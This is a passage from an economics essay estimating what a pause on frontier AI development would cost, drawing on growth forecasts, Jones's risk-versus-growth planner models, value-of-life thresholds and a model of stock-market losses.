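He starts with the roughly 20% of American work tasks that AI could plausibly help with or take over. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. In experiments, AI saved about 27% of the labour cost of a task. Labour makes up a little over half of total cost, so the total cost of a task falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over a decade. He then lowers this figure because the remaining tasks are harder than those in the experiments, and adds the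 effect of extra investment to reach his range for GDP. *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, from his own university, MIT, gives a slightly higher range of 1.1% to 1.6%.

The experiments behind the 27% measured AI at work. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found in 2023 that people using ChatGPT finished professional writing tasks about 40% faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found gains of about 15% among customer-support agents, with the largest gains for the least experienced. Ruan (2026) notes in a survey of the research in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that these results cover particular tasks over short periods. The effects look much smaller across whole labour markets. Ruan cites a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that Danish workers adopted chatbots quickly but that their earnings and recorded hours barely changed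 in the first years.

That gap could mean that the gains are small or that they are late. Firms that adopt a major new technology often spend years reorganising before the gains appear in productivity statistics, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. During those years, measured growth is a poor guide to what a pause would cost, because the benefits of past AI development are still to come.

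Acemoglu's estimate also relies on experiments with AI systems from 2020 to 2023, and the best models now do far more. If firms used AI profitably in all of the exposed 20% of tasks, instead of about a quarter of them, the same multiplication would give a productivity gain of about 2.9% over ten years. Doubling the cost saving as well would bring the gain to 5.7%, or nearly 0.6 percentage points a year. That is within the range estimated by OECD economists, who found that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points to yearly productivity growth in the coming decade. At the OECD's rates, a one-year delay would cost the world between $0.4 trillion and $1.4 trillion a year.

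No plausible change to these inputs brings growth close to 10%. Acemoglu's method assumes that AI only makes existing tasks cheaper, and his result holds only if that is true. If AI also speeds up research, or supplies an effectively unlimited number of new workers, the gains can be far larger than his method allows.

### Bottlenecks and weak links

Amodei expects growth closer to the high end, at 10% to 15% a year in the United States, according to *From AI boom to economic bust*, an October 2026 column in The Korea Times by the Oxford economist Ian Goldin. Goldin calls such hopes an illusion. Much of a rich economy is child care, care for the elderly, construction, hospitality and personal services, where he thinks AI will do little for productivity. Manufacturing, law and banking, where it could do a lot, make up about 20% of the American and British economies. Doubling productivity there,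 he writes, would raise total output by only 20%.

Goldin's argument seriously weakens a forecast of 10% to 15% sustained growth. But what he describes as "only" a 20% rise in output over ten years would add about 1.8 points to growth each year, nearly doubling the American rate. That is more than ten times Acemoglu's highest estimate. If the same gain applied worldwide, a one-year delay would cost about $2 trillion a year for a decade. Even on Goldin's arithmetic, a pause would be expensive unless the gains would come from existing models anyway.

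The 20% is also close to a best case for those sectors, because it requires people to want far more law, banking and manufactured goods as these become cheaper. If people wanted everything in fixed proportions, the freed workers would have to move into care, construction and other sectors to expand output evenly. Producing the original output would take 90% of the former workforce, so total output could rise by only 11%. Even infinite productivity in the AI-friendly sectors would raise output by 25%, because the other 80% of the work would still need doing.

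The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls these remaining tasks "weak links". Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that each of us has about 100 million times as many transistors on our desk as people had in the 1970s, yet we aren't 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. American growth stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification and the arrival of computers. Jones thinks AI could well break that pattern, but only after it has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of the paper, reports that the effects on growth could stay relatively modest for years, even a couple of decades.

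This changes when the losses from a pause would occur. In Jones's account, a one-year pause in 2027 might cost little in the 2030s and a great deal once the last weak links were gone. If the large gains were 20 years away, a 3% discount rate would reduce the present value of each lost dollar to about 55 cents. The loss would still be much bigger than the one based on Acemoglu's estimate, since 55% of $8.9 trillion is about $4.9 trillion a year. Politicians would find it easy to ignore because it would come after they had left office.

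### When AI becomes the workforce

Forecasts of explosive growth rest on a different idea, that AI lets an economy manufacture workers. Human populations grow slowly however high wages are, but a firm can build more chips and run more copies of a model whenever that is profitable. The essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* bases its comparison with pausing electricity in 1880 on simple models of this kind.

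The most detailed public version is GATE, a three-part model from the research institute Epoch AI. Investment in chips and better algorithms increases the computing power available for AI, which lets AI do a larger share of work tasks and more of each. The extra output pays for more investment in AI. An imaginary planner sets investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

Bottlenecks are part of GATE too, and a single parameter, *ρ*, controls them. At zero, spending is spread across tasks in constant shares. The further *ρ* falls below zero, the closer the economy comes to needing every task in fixed proportions. Epoch AI's default is −0.65. To see how much this matters, suppose that AI could do a share *s* of tasks in unlimited quantity and that displaced workers moved to the remaining ones. Effective labour could then grow by at most a factor of

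(1 − *s*)^(1/*ρ* − 1).

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Most that effective labour can grow, fixed proportions | Most that effective labour can grow, GATE's default *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 345 times |

This calculation ignores machines, buildings and land, so it exaggerates the effect on output. But it shows why the two camps disagree so much about the same half-automated economy. If AI reached the middle row's level of automation over ten years, effective labour would grow by about 7% a year with fixed proportions and about 19% with GATE's default.

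Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reports growth of 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3% while automation is under way, or 6% to 60% a year. A follow-up by Potlogea and Ho, *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), finds that growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though explosive growth of 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of them. The follow-up then adds three obstacles: investors become unsure how far automation will go, AI firms capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers never find other tasks. With all three, growth still reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks.

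GATE's creators don't believe its default forecast, which includes growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that rate extremely unlikely, and in October 2026 Goldin still called American growth a "paltry" 2%. The planner in GATE would also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion Stargate project of OpenAI and its partners. Potlogea and Ho say they don't entirely understand why the gap is so large. They take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it could equally mean that investors see obstacles the model leaves out. The lost output also overstates the consumption people would give up at first, because a large part of early output in GATE goes into chips and data centres.

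Several of those obstacles are physical. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a model that includes the cost of expanding chip production quickly, energy limits and the heat from computation. The model has no robots and treats AI software as a perfect substitute for human labour in every task, so it assumes software can do the plumbing and nursing that Goldin's argument relies on. It ignores possible shortages of training data. But it also leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, and growth could be faster than in GATE if AI sped up the discovery of new materials or medicines.

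Jones examined that research channel in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the theory he uses, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, because new ideas get harder to find. He calculates that raising growth from 2% to 10% would require research effort to grow at least five times as fast as it has. He uses 10% as a generous assumption about AI, not as a forecast. Computing power has been growing much more than five times as fast as the scientific workforce, so the requirement looks achievable for research done on a computer, but much harder to meet for research that requires clinical trials or pilot plants.

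GATE lets users cap the size of the largest training run, which approximates a pause on frontier development. Potlogea and Ho don't report a simulation with such a cap. Comparing simulations with and without the cap would give a better estimate than our formula, because existing AI models would keep spreading through the simulated economy after training runs stopped growing.

### Which forecast belongs to which false alarm

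RAND, an American research organisation, ran simulations that nearly separate the two kinds of false alarm. They compare a "Tool World", where AI only ever assists people, with an "Agent World", where autonomous AI can replace them completely. RAND assumed that the AI in Agent World is safe, so Agent World resembles our safe-takeoff case and Tool World resembles the no-takeoff case. Yearly GDP growth is on average 3.8 percentage points lower in Tool World. The median gap is smaller, at 2.6 points, because a minority of runs with very fast growth pull up the average. If a pause kept the world in Tool World for one extra year, it would cost about $2.9 trillion a year using the median gap, or $4.2 trillion using the average.

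This gap is a better value for *g* in the safe-takeoff case than most forecasts, because it subtracts the growth that assistive AI would have produced anyway. RAND's analysts describe the result as an upper bound on the economic gains, but Amodei's forecast and GATE's are both much higher.

| Forecast | Added growth per year (points) | First-year loss from a one-year delay | Closest false alarm |
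|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.09–0.16 | $100–170 billion | no-takeoff |
| OECD | 0.4–1.3 | $0.4–1.4 trillion | no-takeoff |
| Goldin's arithmetic, spread over ten years | 1.8 | $2 trillion | no-takeoff |
| RAND, Agent World against Tool World | 2.6–3.8 | $2.9–4.2 trillion | safe-takeoff |
| Amodei | 8–13 | $9–14 trillion | safe-takeoff |
| GATE with obstacles, 40% of tasks automated | 9 | $10 trillion | safe-takeoff |

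Jones's view fits neither group, because his weak links prevent a takeoff for a decade or two but perhaps not after that. Researchers at Epoch AI expect growth to accelerate sooner. Their *AI in 2040* forecasts growth of about 10% a year by 2035, and one of them predicts that economists will call this insane while people in AI call it far too low.

Potlogea and Ho argue that nobody has good grounds for being nearly certain in either direction. If they are right, estimating the cost requires averaging the table's rows, weighted by probability, as with the two kinds of false alarm. Even a 2% chance of 10% growth adds about $180 billion a year to the expected cost of a one-year delay, slightly more than Acemoglu's highest estimate would add if it were certain.

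## What the lost income is worth

If AI would have made the world economy grow by 10% a year, a one-year pause would reduce output by $8.9 trillion in the first year and about $21 trillion in the tenth. But by the tenth year people would be more than twice as rich as today, so each lost dollar would matter less to them. Adding up the lost dollars therefore overstates the loss of welfare, and overstates it more when forecast growth is faster.

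### How quickly extra income loses its value

Economists use the curvature of utility, γ (gamma), to measure how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Utility is a number for how well off somebody is. If curvature is γ, an extra dollar is worth 1/*x*^γ as much to a person who is *x* times richer.

| Income compared with today | Value of an extra dollar, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
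|---|---|---|---|
| Same | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Twice as high | 50 cents | 25 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Ten times as high | 10 cents | 1 cent | 0.1 cents |

At a curvature of 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. At a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility has an upper limit. The $21 trillion loss in the tenth year counts for about as much as the $8.9 trillion loss in the first year if curvature is 1, but only about as much as a $3.8 trillion loss in the first year if curvature is 2.

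### How much risk a planner would accept for faster growth

Jones, whose argument that "weak links" slow growth appears in the last section, used curvature to ask how dangerous AI would have to be before it was not worth having. He published the model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), but the figures here come from the 2023 working paper.

An imaginary planner decides how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a yearly rate *g*, but has a yearly probability *δ* of killing everybody. One more year of AI raises everyone's consumption by *g*. It also puts at risk the value of being alive, which Jones writes as *v*(*c*): the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for a person who consumes *c*. The planner keeps the AI running as long as *δ* × *v*(*c*) is smaller than *g*, and shuts it down when

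*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*.

American agencies' figures for the value of a statistical life imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Consumption per person was about $40,000, so Jones sets *v* at 6 for an average American today. He assumes growth of 10% and tries yearly risks of 1% and 2%, values he calls "completely made up".

With a 1% risk, the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. At a curvature of 1, *v* rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold to lift *v* from 6 to 10. At a curvature of 2, *v* rises much faster with consumption and reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%.

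| Curvature | Years the AI runs | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, *g* / *δ* is 5. The value of life already exceeds that, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever the curvature of utility.

The table shows how sensitive the answer is to curvature. A planner with a curvature of 1 accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction in return for growth, while a planner with a curvature of 2 accepts a one-in-25 chance.

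### What a year's delay costs in the same model

In Jones's second model, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI for ever, and the whole danger comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Welfare is the sum of everyone's utility over time, with later utility discounted at an effective 2% a year. For a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c* with today's consumption set to 1, and the sum comes to

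7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + *g*).

Total utility is 325 at 2% growth without AI and about 341.7 at 10% growth with it. The planner accepts any extinction risk smaller than the fraction of utility lost by going without AI, which is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even if AI brought infinite consumption on the first day, total utility would be only 350, and the acceptable risk would be 7.1%.

If a planner would accept at most a 4.9% risk of extinction to get AI, then giving up AI for ever is as bad, for that planner, as a 4.9% risk of extinction. Jones doesn't calculate the loss from a delay, but it is easy to calculate with his equations. Suppose the economy grows at 2% for one extra year before growth rises to 10%.

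| Curvature | Acceptable risk for having AI at all | Cost of a one-year delay, in years of today's consumption | Extinction risk that would cost the same as the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 4.0 | 0.72% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.65 | 0.19% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.35 | 0.11% |

The model therefore gives a finite cost even when the sum of lost dollars grew without limit. If we treat everyone in the world as having the average income, 0.65 years of consumption is about $73 trillion, and the four years in the top row are about $440 trillion. Even so, at a curvature of 2, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

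The trade-off changes if AI also helps people live longer. Jones supposes that AI cuts yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy to 200 years.

| Curvature | Acceptable risk, 10% growth only | Acceptable risk, 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Extra years of life don't lose their value in this model the way extra income does. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both change the chance that a person is alive next year. With lower mortality included, a one-year delay at a curvature of 2 costs about 2.9 years of consumption instead of 0.65, equivalent to an extinction risk of about 0.64%. More than three-quarters of that cost comes from longer lives, and curvature hardly affects that part. Jones's formula also keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower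 mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and part of the 29% is the value of people who don't yet exist.

### Growth without AI, and the option to wait

The planner in Jones's first model has to choose between AI and no growth at all. In reality, the economy would keep growing at something like 2% a year, and this makes a big difference. AI then adds only 8 points of growth, and an extinction would also destroy the ordinary growth still to come. At a curvature of 1 the planner now stops when

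*v*(*c*) = (*g* − *g₀*) / *δ* − *g₀* / *ρ*,

where *g₀* is growth without AI and *ρ* is the discount rate. With a 1% yearly risk and a 3% discount rate, the right-hand side is 8 − 0.67, or 7.33. The planner runs the AI for about 13 years instead of 40 and accepts a risk of about 12% instead of 33%. At a curvature of 2 or 3, the planner never turns it on.

A second change brings the model closer to a decision about a pause. Suppose that safety research during a pause lowers the yearly risk by 10% a year, starting from 1%, and that AI would bring 30% growth. Ordinary growth continues in the meantime. At a curvature of 2 and a 3% discount rate, the best policy is to wait about nine years and then run the AI for a little over five years. Without a pause, the planner would run it for about three years. Waiting raises welfare by the equivalent of about 1.2 years of today's consumption per person.

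A similar calculation, published earlier, concluded that pausing was rarely worthwhile. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code. It had found the best pause among nearby options and missed better ones further away. The corrected code finds some pauses worthwhile where the original did not, but this doesn't show that nine years is the right length. The best pause in our example is about six years at a 4% discount rate and about 14 years at 2%.

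If AI was safe all along, a planner who knew this would run it without limit, and waiting nine years to do so would cost about 6 years of today's consumption per person. That is about five times what the same nine-year pause gains if the danger is real. But a planner who didn't know AI was safe, and still feared a 1% risk, would have shut it down after three years anyway. For that planner the pause costs only about 1.8 years of consumption, because they would have given up much of the growth through excessive caution even without the pause.

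### Lives at $10 million each

A simpler way to compare lost income with danger is to put both in dollars. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. American GDP per person is about $85,000, so people should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove a 1% risk, even if they care nothing about future generations.

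Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he accepts that there is little reason to think that amount was optimal. His model assumes that AI development continues and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. If the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1% and spending could remove half of it, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the average is 8.1%, but the best level is zero in about a third of them, mostly where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones says he can't give the exact right number.

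Dividing the loss per person by $10 million gives the threshold. Under Acemoglu's highest estimate, a one-year delay costs 1.56% of a year's income, or about $1,300 per American. The threshold is then about 0.013%, so a pause that removed a one-in-5,000 chance of extinction would be worth its cost. At 10% growth and a curvature of 2, the delay costs 0.65 years of consumption. Consumption per person is $56,000 in Jones's newer data, so the loss is about $36,000 and the threshold is about 0.37%. That is higher than the 0.19% we found earlier because the $10 million covers only the rest of one present-day life, while Jones's model also counts later generations and their higher incomes.

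The same value per life applies to deaths that occur because a pause delays better medicine. If AI would have halved annual mortality from 1% to 0.5%, a one-year delay raises the average person's chance of dying that year by 0.5 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that is a loss of $50,000 per person, more than the lost income. Across 340 million Americans, it amounts to 1.7 million deaths, valued at $17 trillion.

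However, the $10 million applies to an average American of about 40, who has some 40 years left, and most people who die in a given year are much older. If each of them would have gained ten more years, valued at $250,000 a year, the cost falls to $12,500 per person, about a third of the lost income. The halving of mortality is also an assumption Jones chose to illustrate his model, and even a very capable AI could hardly achieve it in its first year.

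The value of life enters both *C* and *L*, so changing it doesn't always change the decision. When the cost of a pause is mostly deaths, doubling the value of life doubles both and leaves the threshold unchanged. When the cost is mostly income, doubling the value of life halves the threshold. Jones tries values from $5 million to $15 million, which would move the 0.37% threshold to about 0.73% at the low end and 0.24% at the high end.

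### When waiting is cheap

So far the planner has known the size of the danger, but a pause can also be valuable because it gives people time to learn how large it is. Suppose that waiting a year gives up a benefit of 1 if the technology is safe, and that the technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous and doing irreversible damage of 50. Waiting costs 0.9 on average. If the year is certain to reveal the danger, waiting saves 5 on average. If the year has only a 10% chance of revealing it, waiting saves 0.5 on average, which is less than it costs.

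Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied this kind of learning in 2024. Jones summarises them as finding that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology when its harm is irreversible. Gradual adoption loses little if the technology keeps improving in the meantime, because firms that wait can later adopt a much better version. A pause on frontier development would stop that improvement, so the finding supports slow deployment of new models more than a halt to training.

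In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by using more of it. Waiting delays the gains, but using the technology more risks irreversible harm. They study a regulator who doesn't know what a firm has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. The policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can scale up the technology in each period and changes as evidence comes in.

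This matters for a false alarm because, if AI's safety becomes clear only when people train and test stronger models, a mistaken total halt produces no evidence that it is mistaken. Under a speed limit, the regulator can raise the cap when results are good, which shortens the delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies that do best in the worst case, the speed limit is the only one that the regulator will always have reason to keep to later. But their proof assumes a regulator who wants what is best for society, whereas Bostrom's fear that officials will extend a pause again and again concerns regulators with other motives. Koh and Sanguanmoo's paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate the cost of any particular delay.

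### Doubts about the premises

The results of Jones's first model depend more on its assumption of a constant yearly risk than on anything except curvature. If every year of running AI is equally dangerous, a pause moves the same dangerous years to a later date, and it saves lives only if the risk falls in the meantime. People who fear a takeoff think that most of the danger lies in the short period when AI first becomes more capable than humans. If humanity gets through that period safely, there is no reason to switch the AI off after 4.5 or 40 years. Jones's second model has a single risk at the start, which is closer to this view, and we use it in our estimates for a one-year delay.

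Jones's choice of curvature is also open to dispute. He cites a large literature in macroeconomics that uses values above 1, and he finds the results at 1 unappealing because a planner would then accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. But disliking a conclusion is weak evidence about how much people value money. The economist Raj Chetty estimated curvature in 2006 from how people change their working hours when wages change, and found it was probably close to 1 and below 2. If Chetty is right, Jones's rows for 2 and 3 understate the value of the lost income. The loss from a one-year delay of 10% growth is about six times as large at a curvature of 1 as at 2.

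Utility may also have no ceiling. A king in the year 1000 could buy more bread and horses than he could ever use, but no antibiotics. New products give people new ways to use their money, so any ceiling may rise as technology improves. A calculation based on today's products would then undervalue AI that invented new ones.

Jones fits his numbers to the average American, and they give absurd results for the poor. At a curvature of 2, utility falls below zero when consumption is less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, the model implies that billions of people have lives worse than death. Even setting that aside, the same curvature implies that a given percentage rise in income is worth ten times as much to somebody with a tenth of the income. Jones notes that poor people would therefore be more willing to gamble on AI. A pause that seems a small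 loss to people in Washington could be a large one to people in Lagos, if AI would have raised incomes at the same rate in both places.

*The AI Dilemma* also simplifies by assuming one decision-maker for the whole world. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* calls the idea that society can decide collectively "a big if". If one country pauses while others continue, it bears much of the cost and may reduce the danger only a little.

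Finally, $10 million per life works badly for large risks. It makes avoiding a 10% risk of death worth $1 million per person, which most people could never pay. The amount they could actually give up is much smaller, so a threshold based on $10 million per life is too low. Jones also mentions a reason the threshold might be too high. His planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, but many people think extinction is far worse. For them, *L* is larger than his figure, and a pause is worthwhile at an even smaller probability of disaster.

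## What investors and markets would lose

Share prices would fall on the day governments announced a pause, years before lost growth showed up in the statistics. In May 2026 Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of that fall to help him protect his own portfolio and judge how much political opposition a pause would meet. In his median case the S&P 500 falls by 27.8% at once and is still down 17.6% a year later.

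### An enforced pause from 2028

McCluskey imagines that governments decide in late 2027, after job losses and worrying accidents, to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts all data centres above a threshold set roughly at the level of the best AI released in 2026. Companies cut their spending on training by 90%, and AI capabilities advance at a fifth of their usual speed. Some of the idle chips serve customers instead, because cheaper computing power attracts more demand. Development resumes in 2030 under moderate regulation, and AI improves half as fast as it otherwise would.

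In the model, AI revenue grows from $930 billion in 2027 to about $200 trillion in 2040 without a pause, compared with $26 trillion with one. A pause also lowers interest rates, which offsets part of the fall in share prices because investors discount future profits less heavily. McCluskey expects rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without. He also assumes a brief panic, in which some investors sell out of fear and others have to sell because they bought shares with borrowed money.

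| Sector | Value before the pause | Fall at once | Fall after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | $3 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Whole index | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centres, which in this estimate are Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The index loses $20 trillion at once and is still down $12.7 trillion a year later. Companies outside AI account for more than half of the recovery because they regain almost everything they lost in the panic.

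McCluskey assumes that without a pause economic growth would rise to 30% a year by 2040, so his model describes the safe-takeoff case. He says this assumption is mostly a guess about what markets will predict in 2028. He doesn't vary it in any of his published tests, so we can't tell from them how far shares would fall if investors expected ordinary growth.

### Why the length of the pause hardly matters

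McCluskey varied six other assumptions. The table shows the immediate fall in the S&P 500 at the low, middle and high settings of each.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | 22.5% | 27.8% | 31.8% | 9.3 |
| How much of AI's value needs new training runs | 22.2% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 9.0 |
| Yearly growth in computing power (40%, 63% slowing to 40%, 80%) | 24.1% | 27.8% | 30.8% | 6.7 |
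| Strictness of regulation after the pause (75%, 50% or 30% of full speed) | 24.5% | 27.8% | 30.3% | 5.8 |
| Length of the pause (1, 2 or 4 years) | 27.5% | 27.8% | 29.6% | 2.1 |
| How many easy uses of AI remain | 27.1% | 27.8% | 28.4% | 1.3 |

The index falls by 18.9% when the first two assumptions are both at their low settings and by 35.9% when both are at their high settings. Quadrupling the length of the pause adds only about two percentage points to the fall.

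Investors lose little from the second year of the pause because they expect growth to be nearly as slow in the years after it. In the revenue forecasts, AI revenue shrinks by 2% in 2028, the first year of the pause, and grows by 33% in 2029, the second. After the pause, regulation holds revenue growth to about 65% of its unrestricted rate, which means 38% in 2030. If the pause ended after one year, the same ratio would give growth of about 39% in 2029, and revenue in every later year would be only about 4% higher.

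Most of the loss comes from what investors expect after 2030. Through 2040, AI companies forgo about $543 trillion of revenue before discounting, less than $2 trillion of it during the pause. Slower growth from 2030 would cause about 80% of the total loss even without a pause, and a two-year pause followed by full-speed growth would cause about 60%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because slower growth causes a larger loss when it starts from a higher level of revenue.

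Governments that recognised a pause was a mistake might lift every restriction. Each extra year of pause would then lower all later revenue by about 17%, not 4%, so its length would matter a good deal. McCluskey doesn't test a full return to normal, and even the mildest regulation he models slows progress by a quarter. Unlike Gan's model, his also doesn't let laboratories catch up after the pause.

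### An $839.5 trillion loss in a $72 trillion market

McCluskey's program also reports two totals that don't fit the rest of his results. They are $111.9 trillion for the present value of forgone AI revenue and $839.5 trillion for the "implied" loss in the market value of AI companies. The implied loss is nearly 23 times the $37 trillion that the four AI sectors are worth before the pause, which is impossible because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

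The larger total is exactly 7.5 times the smaller one. The 7.5 looks like a price-to-sales ratio, which analysts multiply by one year's sales to estimate a company's value. That value already reflects expected sales in later years, so multiplying the ratio by 13 years of revenue counts future sales twice.

Market value depends on the share of revenue that becomes profit. The AI sectors immediately lose $15.8 trillion in market value, about 14% of the $111.9 trillion in lost revenue, so the two figures are consistent if shareholders expect to keep about 14 cents of each dollar of revenue. That is a believable average, although Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, is far more profitable. The $20 trillion fall in the index is therefore plausible, and the $839.5 trillion figure is best ignored.

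Even the $111.9 trillion, which implies a discount rate of about 16% a year, gets more than half its value from 2038 to 2040.

### Share prices, output and welfare

Adding a $20 trillion fall in share prices to the lost growth we calculated earlier would count much of the same loss twice. Share prices are investors' estimates of profits for decades ahead, and a pause lowers those estimates because it would lower future output. The fall doesn't itself destroy $20 trillion of goods and services.

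Customers also usually gain more from AI than they pay for it, and share prices don't include that extra gain. If weaker companies used a pause to catch up with the leaders and undercut them, the leaders' shares would fall even though their customers paid less.

In the no-takeoff case, investors who had paid more for shares because they expected a takeoff would have lost that extra money anyway once they learned none was coming. A pause would only make them lose it sooner. Share prices could fall as far as in the safe-takeoff case, even though the world would lose much less.

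Lower share prices reduce output when shareholders spend less. In *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn uses an estimate that Americans spend 2.7 cents less a year for every dollar of share wealth they lose. At that rate, a $20 trillion fall would cut annual spending by about $540 billion, or 1.6% of American GDP, if Americans owned all the shares. After a year, with the index partly recovered, the cut would be about 1% of GDP.

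The welfare loss depends on who bears it. Much of the spending cut would fall on wealthy shareholders, to whom a lost dollar matters less, as the discussion of curvature showed. If the cut led to layoffs, people with much lower incomes would bear some of the loss.

### Would a pause cause a recession?

Estimates of how much American growth came from AI in 2026 differ by more than a factor of three. Bloomberg Economics, cited earlier, put AI's share at about half, or one percentage point, while the bank Barclays put it at a quarter. Capital Economics, a research firm, expects AI investment to add about 0.3 percentage points this year, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*. For the first half of 2025, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth, Fortune (2025) reported.

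Imports explain much of the difference. American companies spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment in them, but they buy most of the equipment abroad. A chip made in Taiwan counts towards Taiwan's output, so it adds nothing to American GDP when an American company installs it.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, simulated the boom in FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, assuming that companies import 75% of the extra investment. Data centres alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%, and data centres and higher share prices together had raised it by about 0.6%. If both the investment and the share-price gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, well short of a recession.

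McCluskey's pause is a larger shock than the one Furman simulated, but Furman has also considered something close to it. He told The Wall Street Journal that a 30% fall in share prices and a complete halt to data-centre building would not be enough to cause a recession, according to Sky News Arabia's *ماذا لو انفجرت فقاعة الذكاء الاصطناعي في أميركا؟*. Countries that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, are at greater risk, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

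Even without a recession, the slump could be the larger part of the cost in a no-takeoff case. Half a percent of American GDP is about $170 billion, while under Acemoglu's forecast a one-year delay would cost the United States only about $30 billion to $50 billion of output in its first year. But some of the lost demand would free workers and credit for other uses. Furman notes that the boom came when the economy was already at full employment, and that higher interest rates were holding back housing and other investment.

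The reassuring estimates could still be wrong. In Furman's simulation, people form expectations from past patterns in the data, so they don't panic at the news that governments consider AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. American households also hold about 35% of their wealth in shares, up from 26% at the dot-com peak in 2000, according to the *WSJ*, via Newsbomb.

Debt may be the greater danger, and the potential losses depend on when the pause comes. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, estimates that an immediate crash would cause about $50 billion of losses on data-centre loans, according to Flash.gr, citing the *WSJ*. If borrowing grows as he expects and the crash comes in about two years, he says the losses could reach $2 trillion. McCluskey's pause begins in 2028, when lenders would have far more at stake than in 2026, so it could set off a banking crisis that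 the same pause in 2026 would not have caused.

### How markets reacted in the autumn of 2026

Share prices depended on AI even more than output did. NDTV reported that the S&P 500 gained nearly $33 trillion in value between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and September 2026, and that 20 companies, most of them tied to AI, produced almost three-quarters of the rise. McCluskey's immediate fall would erase about three-fifths of that gain.

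Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him. The S&P 500 closed down only 0.48% the following Monday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure* reported that two funds that hold chip companies' shares lost 4.4% and 5.3%. But the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta rose 2.8%.

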